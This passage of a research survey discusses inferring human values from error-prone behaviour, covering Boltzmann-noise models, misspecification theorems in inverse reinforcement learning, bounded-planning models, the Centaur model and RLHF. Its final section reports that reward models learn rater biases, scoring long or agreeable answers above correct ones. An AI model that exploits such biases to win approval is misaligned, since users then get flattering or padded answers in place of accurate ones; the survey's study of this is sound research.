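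An observer who sees only Beth's long walk could conclude that she is avoiding temptation or that her choices are very noisy. If the noodle shop is closed, she may also have been heading there without knowing that it was closed. The more strongly she believed it was open, the more her walk suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether she likes them. The program assigns a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, type, discounting and noise, so it can allow for all these explanations.

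Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the routes, after showing them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it, rather than to explanations based on a wish for variety or a long walk. This suggests that the program explains simple behaviour much as people do. It doesn't show that people are right about each other's values, because Alice and Beth are fictional.

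### Ninety-nine dull days

An observer who chooses the explanation that predicts behaviour most accurately may reject the right one, even when it is among the candidates. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could get all 100 right. But if the second observer also wrongly expects the person to rest on two of the working days, their accuracy drops to 98%, which is lower than that of the observer who has the motive wrong.

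Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that more detailed predictions would favour the right motive, since a student revising for an exam reads differently from somebody reading for pleasure. They call the objection reasonable but mention a precedent against it from language modelling. Linguists thought sentences had a tree structure, yet as of 2017 the models that best predicted the next word mostly treated language as a simple sequence.

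Changing the situation is a better test. If a short cut to the goal appears, the person will take it, while the first observer will predict another boring day. But this doesn't always work. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would carry on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking makes accurate predictions in a wide range of hypothetical situations, so they conclude that standard methods would not find his true values even with unlimited data from such situations.

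### Learning the planner along with the reward function

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases their program could consider. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner from data instead. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers are modelled on the steps of a standard planning algorithm but contain adjustable numbers. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. A program can infer the planner and the values together by adjusting the network, the reward function or both until the policy matches a person's behaviour.

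They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this was impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. One planner then has to fit the person's behaviour on thousands of different maps. But this assumption still allows the reversed account, in which the person is consistently bad at pursuing the opposite values.

To exclude it, they tried two further assumptions separately. The first was that the observer already knows the person's reward function for some tasks and can learn the planner from those. The second was that the person is close to optimal, which they applied by training the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent before fitting it to the person's behaviour.

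The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. They used six kinds of planner: optimal, naive discounting, sophisticated discounting, short-sighted, and overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each planner had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without, making twelve in all. The program saw 8,000 demonstrations from each. When it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them, it learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.

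Shah and colleagues then gave each inferred reward function to an optimal planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner collected. The table shows their results averaged over the six planners without noise and the six with it. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids with the same rewards but moved walls.

| How the observer modelled the planner | Reward collected, no noise | Reward collected, Boltzmann noise | Actions predicted |
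|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Network trained to have Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 62% |
| Network and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 64% |
| Network and rewards learned together, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no network | 96% | 48% | 26% |

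The method that learned everything from behaviour alone predicted actions best but was almost useless for finding the values. Its network learned to predict the person's actions from a reward function that was of little use to an ordinary planner. The exact planning algorithm made the worst predictions but was best at recovering the values of the noiseless demonstrators. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which lowers every method's prediction scores. Even so, choosing a method by its prediction accuracy would have meant using the worst one for inferring values.

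When the simulated person's choices had no noise, assuming that the person was optimal did as well as learning their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still shows the observer where it is. Learning the biases helped most with noisy discounters. For the naive discounter, the network trained on known rewards led to 98.5% of the possible reward, against 77.3% for the network that assumed only Boltzmann noise.

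Shah and colleagues judged that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a network instead of an exact algorithm. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact algorithm led to 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planners led to 86% to 89%. That was a limitation of a small network in 2019, and a better one might remove it. But a starting assumption would still be needed, because the version without one already made the most accurate predictions.

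### When errors reveal more than perfect choices

If an observer does know a person's bias, the bias can make the person's values easier to infer. A perfectly rational Alice always goes to the café, whether it is better than the donut store by 1 or by 10. If she has Boltzmann noise and goes to the café 73% of the time, an observer who knows that β = 1 can infer that the café is better by 1. Chan and colleagues proved that in some simple cases an observer can identify the reward function completely from Boltzmann-noisy behaviour but can learn nothing about it from rational behaviour.

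They tested this for eight kinds of error, including Boltzmann noise, optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. They generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and allowed 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew exactly how the simulated person planned. For seven of the eight errors, at least one strength of the error made the person's behaviour more informative about the reward function than a rational person's. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, often made it harder to infer the reward function.

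A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver merging into a lane of traffic may care a lot or a little about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars in either case. A driver who plans only three steps ahead does the same if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters enough. An observer had to infer which of four possible reward functions the driver had, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right. After watching the short-sighted driver, the observer did about as well as someone who gives the true reward function a probability of 50%. After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer did no better than a blind guess.

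These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann noise but the person had a systematic bias, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

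But the observer's model didn't have to be exactly right. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply.

### How far a small error can spread

Approximate models helped in those experiments, but a nearly correct model of a person doesn't always lead to nearly correct inferences about their values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observed actions there is a person whom the model describes almost perfectly in every situation but whose inferred values are badly wrong.

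One of their examples works like a dial that a person can set anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that people who prefer the lowest settings are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 0.7. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they choose it about once in a thousand times, so the model is very nearly right about them. But an observer using the model who sees only a setting in that interval will infer that the person likes high settings, while someone who knew about this oddity would infer that the person likes low ones.

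Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the oddity has to occur at exactly the actions that the observer sees. They also proved a more encouraging result:

E[(θ̂ − θ\*)²] ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here θ\* is the true value of what the observer is trying to infer, θ̂ is the estimate, and E averages over the data the observer might see. D measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's in the situations the person reaches. The constant c reflects how sharply behaviour changes the plausibility of different values. Halving D halves the upper limit on the average squared error.

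The result assumes a property called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption.

The limit can also be very loose. They derive a formula for how much a wrong discount factor (the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay) can contribute to D. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.98 and an observer who assumes 0.99, the formula allows D to be as large as 200, so the limit guarantees little unless c is very large.

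In experiments, the inferred values were more accurate than the formula guarantees. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward or take a riskier route to a more distant goal, and the observer had to infer what the goal was worth. The person either underestimated the risk of slipping or was too short-sighted. In a game called Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred values each time, including in a test that used a policy imitating ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. However, the observer had to infer only one number in every experiment.

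### Theorems about every possible reward function

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors an observer can tolerate in their model of behaviour, allowing any reward function and assuming unlimited data. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can tolerate none. One who assumes Boltzmann noise will still infer a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, as long as every action has some chance of occurring and the best action in each situation is also the most common.

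Alice meets this condition if she goes to the café on 73% of evenings, whatever the exact form of her noise. She fails it when the smell of frying reduces her visits to 27%. So Boltzmann noise tolerates errors only if the best choice remains the most common. In those cases, copying Alice's most common choice would work just as well. A reward function might still help in new environments, but Skalse and Abate show that the standard models can't guarantee this when the effects of actions change.

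They also found that the observer must know the person's discount factor exactly to be sure of inferring the right optimal behaviour. In 2022 they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results, and left the question for later work. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed.

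For this they measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. The measure ignores the overall size of the rewards. They showed that any difference between the true discount factor and the assumed one, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5, which they call very large. So can any mistake in the observer's model of how actions change the world.

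A tiny difference in discounting can matter a lot. Suppose the observer believes that Alice's discount factor is 0.98. Add two items to her reward function: 980 points for entering the café and a penalty of 1,000 points one step later, when she leaves. At a factor of 0.98, the later penalty is equivalent to losing 980 points now, so the two items cancel and the observer can't tell from her behaviour whether they are there. If the true factor is 0.99, the later penalty is equivalent to losing 990 points now, and the two items together amount to a penalty of 10 for visiting the café. If the café is only 1 point better than the donut store, a machine that uses the inferred rewards with the true factor will send her for donuts.

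Skalse and Abate also proved that, under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. If Alice goes to the café on 50.1% of evenings and an observer records 49.9%, the observer will infer the opposite of her true preference. This is a serious error if she cares a great deal but chooses carelessly, and her choices alone can't rule that out.

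These theorems are compatible with Hong and colleagues' results because they concern different things. Hong and colleagues put a limit on the average error under an assumption about how behaviour depends on values, and they assume that only one set of values fits the data best. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over a huge range of reward functions, most of which nobody would attribute to a person. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between the numbers that describe two reward functions, since two reward functions can be close in that sense and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues mention this choice of distance as a limitation.

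An observer could avoid the discounting problem by ruling out strange reward functions, such as one that adds 980 points at the café door and subtracts 1,000 at the exit. Skalse and Abate suggest this restriction, but point out that the true reward function must be among those that remain. The restriction is therefore another normative assumption.

### Watching someone who is still learning

Most of this work treats a person's errors as fixed. An exception is Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, in which some of the simulated players had stopped training too early. Small departures from the observer's model again produced small errors in the inferred landing site.

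In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) turn this into a mathematical problem in which an observer tries to infer the goals of someone who acts poorly at first but improves with experience. In one version, the learner is "no-regret": their average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In another, their behaviour gradually approaches optimal behaviour with Boltzmann noise. The researchers prove guarantees for several inference methods in these settings, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

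This assumes that a person will become nearly optimal, which is weaker than assuming they already are. It suits someone learning a game or a commute, who can try again the next day. But the flat-hunter may rent only five or six flats in her life. If she starts to check for damp after the third, the observer has few later choices to learn from about how much damp matters to her.

### Biases that fit in a line of code

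Each of Chan and colleagues' eight errors changes one part of a single planning equation, and one adjustable number controls its strength. Evans and colleagues' program makes Alice walk into temptation and Beth avoid it just by changing the delay passed to one function, which is d + 1 for Alice and 0 for Beth. Such biases take only a few bits to specify, but what the flat-hunter overlooks depends on her memories and habits.

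Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may have systematic errors very different from the ones they simulated. The simulated people also have reward functions because a programmer wrote them, whereas researchers still dispute whether real people have them. The failures in these experiments are therefore easier to generalise than the successes. If a method can't recover the values of a simulated person whose only error takes a single line of code to write, there is little reason to trust it with real people. But a method that succeeds has only been shown to handle errors that its designers knew how to write down.

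## What records of human decisions show about error

Records of real decisions contain errors that no programmer wrote in. They can therefore help to show how much pattern there is in human error and how large a model must be to predict it. The argument about the noise term depends on both questions.

### Different answers to the same question

Psychologists often describe a response with the formula

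R = f(S) + ε

where S is the question, f is a fixed rule, and ε is an error drawn afresh each time from a bell curve. Boltzmann noise has a similar form, since it amounts to adding a fresh random error to the value of each option. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, in *Noise in Cognition*, review evidence that human errors often don't fit this description.

People are inconsistent. When offered the same two gambles twice, they switch their choice about 25% of the time if the gambles have similar average payouts. Part of this switching occurs because people tend to become steadily more cautious as they repeat their choices, but more than 14% of repeated choices remain inconsistent after researchers allow for this trend. People switch more often when the average payouts are closer, as the Boltzmann formula implies.

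The Boltzmann formula predicts too many mistakes when one gamble is better than another for anyone who prefers more money to less. Suppose one gamble gives a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, while another gives a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first is better in this way, and its average payout is £5.50, against £4.50 for the other. If people value gambles at their average payout, the formula implies that they make as many mistakes on this pair as on any other pair with a £1 gap. But when one gamble was better in this way, people were inconsistent on only 2.4% of pairs in one experiment and 5.5% in another.

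Sanborn and colleagues favour an explanation in which the randomness affects how a person values money. The person uses a slightly different utility function on each occasion, but all of these functions rank more money above less, so the person nearly always chooses the better gamble. One interpretation is that the person has fixed values and works them out imprecisely. Another is that someone who picks the safe gamble on Monday and the risky one on Tuesday wanted different things on the two days and made no mistake on either. In that case the randomness belongs in the reward function, and an observer who puts it all in the planner will mistake some of the person's wishes for errors.

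Some human error repeats when people face the same choice again. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people combined several visual cues to choose a category, and saw some trials more than once. About two-thirds of the participants' shortfall from ideal reasoning was random, meaning that it changed when a trial was repeated. The other third or so was systematic, in a task with no temptation, no time to forget anything and a clear right answer.

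### Errors that depend on earlier errors

Even the random part of behaviour has a pattern. Estimates show it more clearly than choices between two options, where very different kinds of noise produce almost the same results. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times, without feedback. If their errors had followed a bell curve, the changes from each interval to the next would have too. Instead, most changes were small and a few were very large. Changes about five standard deviations or more below the average happened about once in 740 presses. Under a bell curve, they would happen about once in 3.5 million.

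The errors were also related over long stretches. Someone who was running slow tended to still be running slow many presses later, and these swings ranged in length from a few presses to hundreds. In this pattern, called *1/f noise*, each doubling of swing length adds the same amount of variance. A record of 1,024 presses covers nine doublings, from swings of two presses to one that lasts the whole record. Averaging the presses in groups of 32 removes roughly the five doublings with the shortest swings, so the averages keep about four-ninths of the original variance, compared with one thirty-second if the errors were independent.

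An observer who assumes independent errors will therefore become confident too quickly. This is a milder problem than bias because slow swings have no preferred direction, so they still average out over a long enough record, although that record may have to be very long.

Sanborn and colleagues propose that these patterns arise because people consider one hypothesis at a time, as the world is too uncertain for anyone to calculate every probability exactly. People start with one hypothesis, change it slightly and compare the two. If the new hypothesis is more probable, they move to it. If it is half as probable, they move to it half the time. If they repeat this often enough, they visit each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. Statisticians use the same procedure, called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, for problems too large to solve exactly.

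In a sampling model, each thought resembles the one before, so successive errors are related. A version that runs several searches side by side, and sometimes swaps them, also produces sudden jumps and slow swings. This version fitted the great majority of participants in a price-forecasting experiment better than models without sampling.

The same procedure can produce biases. People stop after a few samples, so their answers stay near where they started. Someone who has just heard the number 80 starts near 80 and doesn't move far, which would explain anchoring. On this account, the random and systematic parts of an error have the same source, so a modeller can't get the random part right while leaving the bias for later.

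If the proposal is correct, errors can have a lot of pattern and still be simple to describe, because the sampling procedure takes only a few lines to write. But the procedure draws its samples from the person's own beliefs and memories. Whether the flat-hunter thinks of damp in ten minutes depends on where her thoughts start and which thoughts lie close together, and the procedure doesn't specify either. Sanborn and colleagues have not yet extended their model to choices based on preference, and most of the evidence for sudden jumps and slow swings comes from estimates and response times.

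### Inferring how long someone thinks

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer from behaviour how much computation a person puts into a decision. They argue against Boltzmann noise with the example of a traveller looking for prizes in mazes. The traveller walks to a blue star when it is the only one, but prefers an orange star when both are easy to find. In another maze, the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to work out, and the traveller goes to the blue one. Boltzmann noise can't explain this change because it makes the probability of choosing an option depend on how good the option is, not on how hard that is to discover.

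In their model, a person facing a decision first draws a budget b from a personal range of budgets, then searches for b steps and acts on the results so far. The observer never sees b, so the observer adds up the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

Here a is the action, s is the situation and R is the reward function. The observer looks for the reward function and the range of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable. Running a separate search for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use searches that can stop at any point with a usable answer. A search of 20 steps then also gives the results for every smaller budget.

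They tried the method on simulated travellers in mazes, people describing colours and online chess. In the colour game, a speaker sees three patches and has to describe one so that a partner picks it. A speaker who doesn't think about the partner calls a purple patch "purple", but one who notices that another patch is also purplish may call it "blue". The budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning in the colour game and the number of positions searched in chess.

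The table shows how often each model predicted correctly. For the mazes and colours, "fitted noise" means Boltzmann noise. For chess, it means a fitted number for how much players rely on their habitual moves.

| What the model predicted | No search | Fixed search | Fitted noise | Fitted budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze (simulated travellers) | 5% | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| Colour the speaker meant, budgets by skill | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
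| Colour the speaker meant, budgets by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Colour the listener picked, budgets by skill | 80.4% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Next chess move, budgets by player's rating | 42.1% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The only large gain is in the mazes, where the simulated travellers followed exactly the planning rule that the observer assumed. The alternatives were also easy to beat, since blind guessing among four directions would be right about 25% of the time. Even under these ideal conditions, the method was better at finding how far ahead the travellers looked (their budgets) than what they wanted (their rewards). It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues conclude that the remaining mistakes came from errors in the inferred rewards.

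The budget model predicted real people's decisions about as well as fitted noise did. In chess, it led by about 48 moves out of 12,040. In the colour game, it did slightly worse than noise when the researchers fitted one range of budgets to each level of difficulty.

The budgets look sensible. The weakest pairs in the colour game seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. Chess players with higher ratings had larger budgets, as did players in slower games. Budgets also rose with the opponent's rating. People may think harder against strong opponents, but online players usually meet opponents of similar strength, so this may be an effect of their own rating.

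In chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, and learned from past games how promising each position was. Because they did not infer players' values, their chess results show whether a budget helps to predict moves, but not whether it helps to separate values from errors.

### Predicting what people overlook

A budget is a single number, like the five considerations in Christiano's argument, so the chess model needs something else to determine which moves a player considers. Before fitting any budgets, Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about six million moves to predict human play. The search concentrates on moves the network rates as likely, and the budget sets only how long the search lasts.

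The chess model partly predicts what people overlook, but it learned to do this from six million examples, not from the idea that people's thinking is limited. The network also cannot distinguish a strong move that players failed to see from one they saw and disliked, because players don't make the move in either case.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, supplied this knowledge by hand. Their simulated person searches for a plan until a random budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. During the search, the probability of exploring a situation s next is

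P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the distance from there to the goal, and γ is the amount of noise. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but it applies to what the person thinks about instead of what the person does.

The difference shows in a puzzle where a player has to collect one of three gems. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once, so a player who doesn't look far enough ahead can use up a key and permanently lose access to the gem they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the player's goal during ten runs, six of which involved detours or failure. Their program's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for a program that assumed Boltzmann noise in the player's actions.

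The researchers also tested the program on the behaviour of five people, who each supplied 30 runs. This test checked whether its guesses were correct, which its agreement with eight onlookers could not establish. Three-quarters of the way through a run, the program's best guess was correct 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in a word-spelling block puzzle with five possible goals. A model of limited planning could therefore usually identify people's goals, even though they had not planned by its rules. However, it only had to choose from a short list of goals in a game.

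The rough estimate of distance matters a great deal because it determines which possibilities the simulated person explores. When simulated players in the word puzzle used a cruder estimate than the program assumed, the program's accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Wrong assumptions about the budget never lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the larger fall to the erratic behaviour that the cruder estimate causes.

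In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two more kinds of mistake. Their simulated person can carry out a plan badly, for example by dropping a block, or temporarily confuse the goal with something similar. One player who means to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer". Human observers recognised the intended word as soon as the four letters were in place. The program with Boltzmann noise rated "reap" more likely, because getting from "paer" to "reap" takes fewer moves than getting to "pear".

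In one run of the gem puzzle, the player wanted the red gem and wasted a key on the first of two doors blocking it. The human observers recognised this goal at once. The Boltzmann program came to favour the yellow gem as the player's goal, since it was the only gem the player could still reach. It treated the player's failure to reach the red gem as evidence that the player had never wanted it.

Across all runs, the full model had a correlation of 0.87 with human guesses in the gem puzzle and 0.86 in the word puzzle. The simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were slips of action. Boltzmann noise also did well on the short-sighted plans in the word puzzle, perhaps because players needed only one or two moves to undo them. A crude noise term can apparently be good enough if people correct their mistakes quickly. Alanqary and colleagues found that human observers also inferred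 the goals well, even though they identified slips of action accurately only 20% of the time.

In the gem puzzle, the simulated player fails to account for keys because Alanqary and colleagues gave it an estimate of distance that ignores doors. They could program this error directly because a puzzle about doors and keys contains little else to forget. A person in a flat can forget many more things, and nobody has a list of them.

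*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that infers a player's goal without starting from a short list of candidates. The program generates possible goals from the arrangement of the blocks, so that a block marked "i" on top of one marked "n" suggests the word "pink", and then checks each goal against the player's moves. It combines limited search with Boltzmann noise in the choice of actions. Researchers who model limited thinking have thus still kept random noise to cover whatever the search doesn't explain.

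### Small theories and a very large model

Most theories of choice in psychology are small, and each applies to one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, uses a few adjustable numbers, such as how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases, to describe how people choose between gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model for many tasks.

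Researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers left the original numbers unchanged and added roughly 100 million more, an increase of about 0.15%.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually did, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%. The small theories averaged 0.56, or 57%. The language model without the extra training scored 0.58, about the same as the small theories. Centaur beat the small theories in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had a small theory to compare.

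Centaur's lead over the small theory was larger on an experiment with three slot machines, which was not in its training data. Centaur scored 0.42 and the small theory 0.98, where lower is better. These scores are equivalent to giving the choices people made probabilities of 66% and 38%, compared with 33% for blind guessing. When researchers changed the story of a task Centaur had been trained on from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the small theory 0.61.

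These results show that the small theories miss a lot of predictable behaviour, but not how complicated that behaviour is. A model that works sets only an upper limit on the size needed, because a much smaller one might do as well.

The upper limit is also very loose. An average lead of 0.13 equals 0.19 bits per choice, or about 2 million bits if it held over all the choices in the collection. The 100 million added numbers take up about 1.6 billion bits when stored at 16 bits each, not counting the underlying language model. Centaur therefore adds hundreds of times more bits than it saves when the length of the model is added to the length of the data. But a trained network usually contains far less information than its storage space allows, so this calculation doesn't give Centaur's true complexity either.

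One experiment shows how much Centaur's advantage can shrink. Participants chose between two products after seeing recommendations from four experts, who were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable. Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate an explanation of the choices. The explanation was that people pick the product with more recommendations and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

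Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert had recommended it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations brought the score down to 71.7, so a rule that fits in one sentence matched a model with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues present only one such case, so it isn't known in how many of the other experiments this would work.

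The improved rule predicts the choices but doesn't show whether they are mistakes. Suppose the 90% expert prefers product A, the 80% and 70% experts prefer B, and the last one likes both. If the experts err independently, the first expert's preference gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, and the other two give odds of 4 · 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, in favour of B. B is therefore slightly more likely to be the better product, and choosing A is a mistake that barely lowers the chance of getting the better one. We can conclude this only if we know what the percentages mean and assume that the participant wants the better product.

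### Accurate prediction without values

Centaur has no part that represents what a person wants. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes a Centaur experiment as a loop. The model receives the instructions and everything that has happened so far, and returns the next response, which is added to its next input. The model is therefore a policy, similar to the fixed routine that Armstrong and Mindermann paired with a reward of zero.

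*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a related criticism. It calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism by which people think. It adds that the same method could probably fit any statistically regular data, whether or not people produced them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games much better than an artificial player's (64% against 35%). But that test doesn't answer theVIP criticism about what the method would learn from other data, because Centaur had been trained on human choices.

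The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the collection of experiments is a valuable resource. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* describes a more damaging charge, based on later research suggesting that Centaur had mostly memorised patterns in its training data. Binz and colleagues had not replied to Live Science when it published. If the charge is right, Centaur's accuracy is partly an illusion, and its scores overstate how well it would predict people outside experiments like the ones it learned from.

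Centaur reproduces human errors. In the spaceship task, players choose a ship that usually flies to one of two planets, and then look for treasure there. Suppose a ship flies to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure. A player who plans ahead will switch ships, since the other one goes to that planet more often, while a player who simply repeats a choice that led to treasure will take the same ship again. People use either strategy or a mix of the two. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game with its own earlier choices as input, it produced a similar range of strategies.

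*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) re-examines this result, treating planning ahead as optimal and repeating rewarded choices as suboptimal. It agrees that Centaur reproduces the human pattern of errors, and points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead when it chooses a ship. Nothing in Centaur marks either strategy as a mistake. Researchers can call repeating rewarded choices a mistake because they know the rules of the game and assume that players want treasure.

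### Experiments that come with a goal

Errors are also easy to define and measure in the key-pressing experiment, the gem puzzle and chess, because the goal is known: three seconds, a named gem or checkmate. This is harder for choices between gambles. Sanborn and colleagues note that experimenters in those studies ask for preferences instead of correct answers, which makes it more difficult to model what a participant meant to choose.

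Even when observers agree on a person's goal, the person may be pursuing a different one. A strong chess player who is letting a niece win may deliberately leave a queen undefended, which a weak player might do by accident. The budget model assumes that both players want to win, so it can only explain the strong player's move by a short search or a bad habit.

Records of decisions don't contain people's true values, so researchers can use them to check predicted choices but not inferred values. A machine that learned from everyday purchases might have billions of choices, but nobody would have assigned the shoppers a goal to check its inferences against.

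## What language models trained on human preferences show

Developers of language models routinely infer what people want from what they choose. They show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and fit a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers. They train the language model to write answers that score highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and its standard form treats all human error as random noise.

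### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this model is also called the Boltzmann-rational model. In this case there are two options and β is fixed at 1. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters prefer answer a to answer b, the best-fitting score for a is higher than the score for b by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

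The difference is 0.85 whatever the raters' reasons were. Errors that favour neither answer bring the percentage closer to 50 and shrink the difference. Errors that favour one answer raise its score, because the formula has no separate term for them.

Suppose raters compare a short, correct answer with a long one that contains a subtle mistake. Three in ten check the facts and choose the short answer. The others are in a hurry and choose the long one because it looks thorough, so the reward model scores the long answer 0.85 higher. If this happens on thousands of prompts, length will predict the raters' choices better than correctness does, and the reward model will score answers as if people valued length.

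The next stage of training can magnify this. Developers usually add a penalty, with a strength λ, for departing from the language model's original behaviour. The ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of writing answer y and π(y) is the new one. If λ is 0.1, an advantage of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 4,800, although real training generally stops far short of the ideal. A popular method called *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly. It relies on the same two formulas, so it absorbs the raters' errors in the same way.

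Some biases in human feedback persist however large the dataset is. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists several, such as a tendency to agree and a preference for whichever option comes first or last.

### Length, agreement and unchecked mistakes

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured the effect of length using 30,847 judgements by 227 real raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the raters chose the longer one about 73% of the time. DPO training on these judgements raised the average length of a small language model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words). It raised the average for a model 16 times larger by 68 tokens.

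The preference for longer answers may partly reflect what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough explanations above vague ones, and that some users ask for detail. But length can also make raters look more discerning than they are. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison and chose the higher-quality answer more often than chance. By one estimate, about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length.

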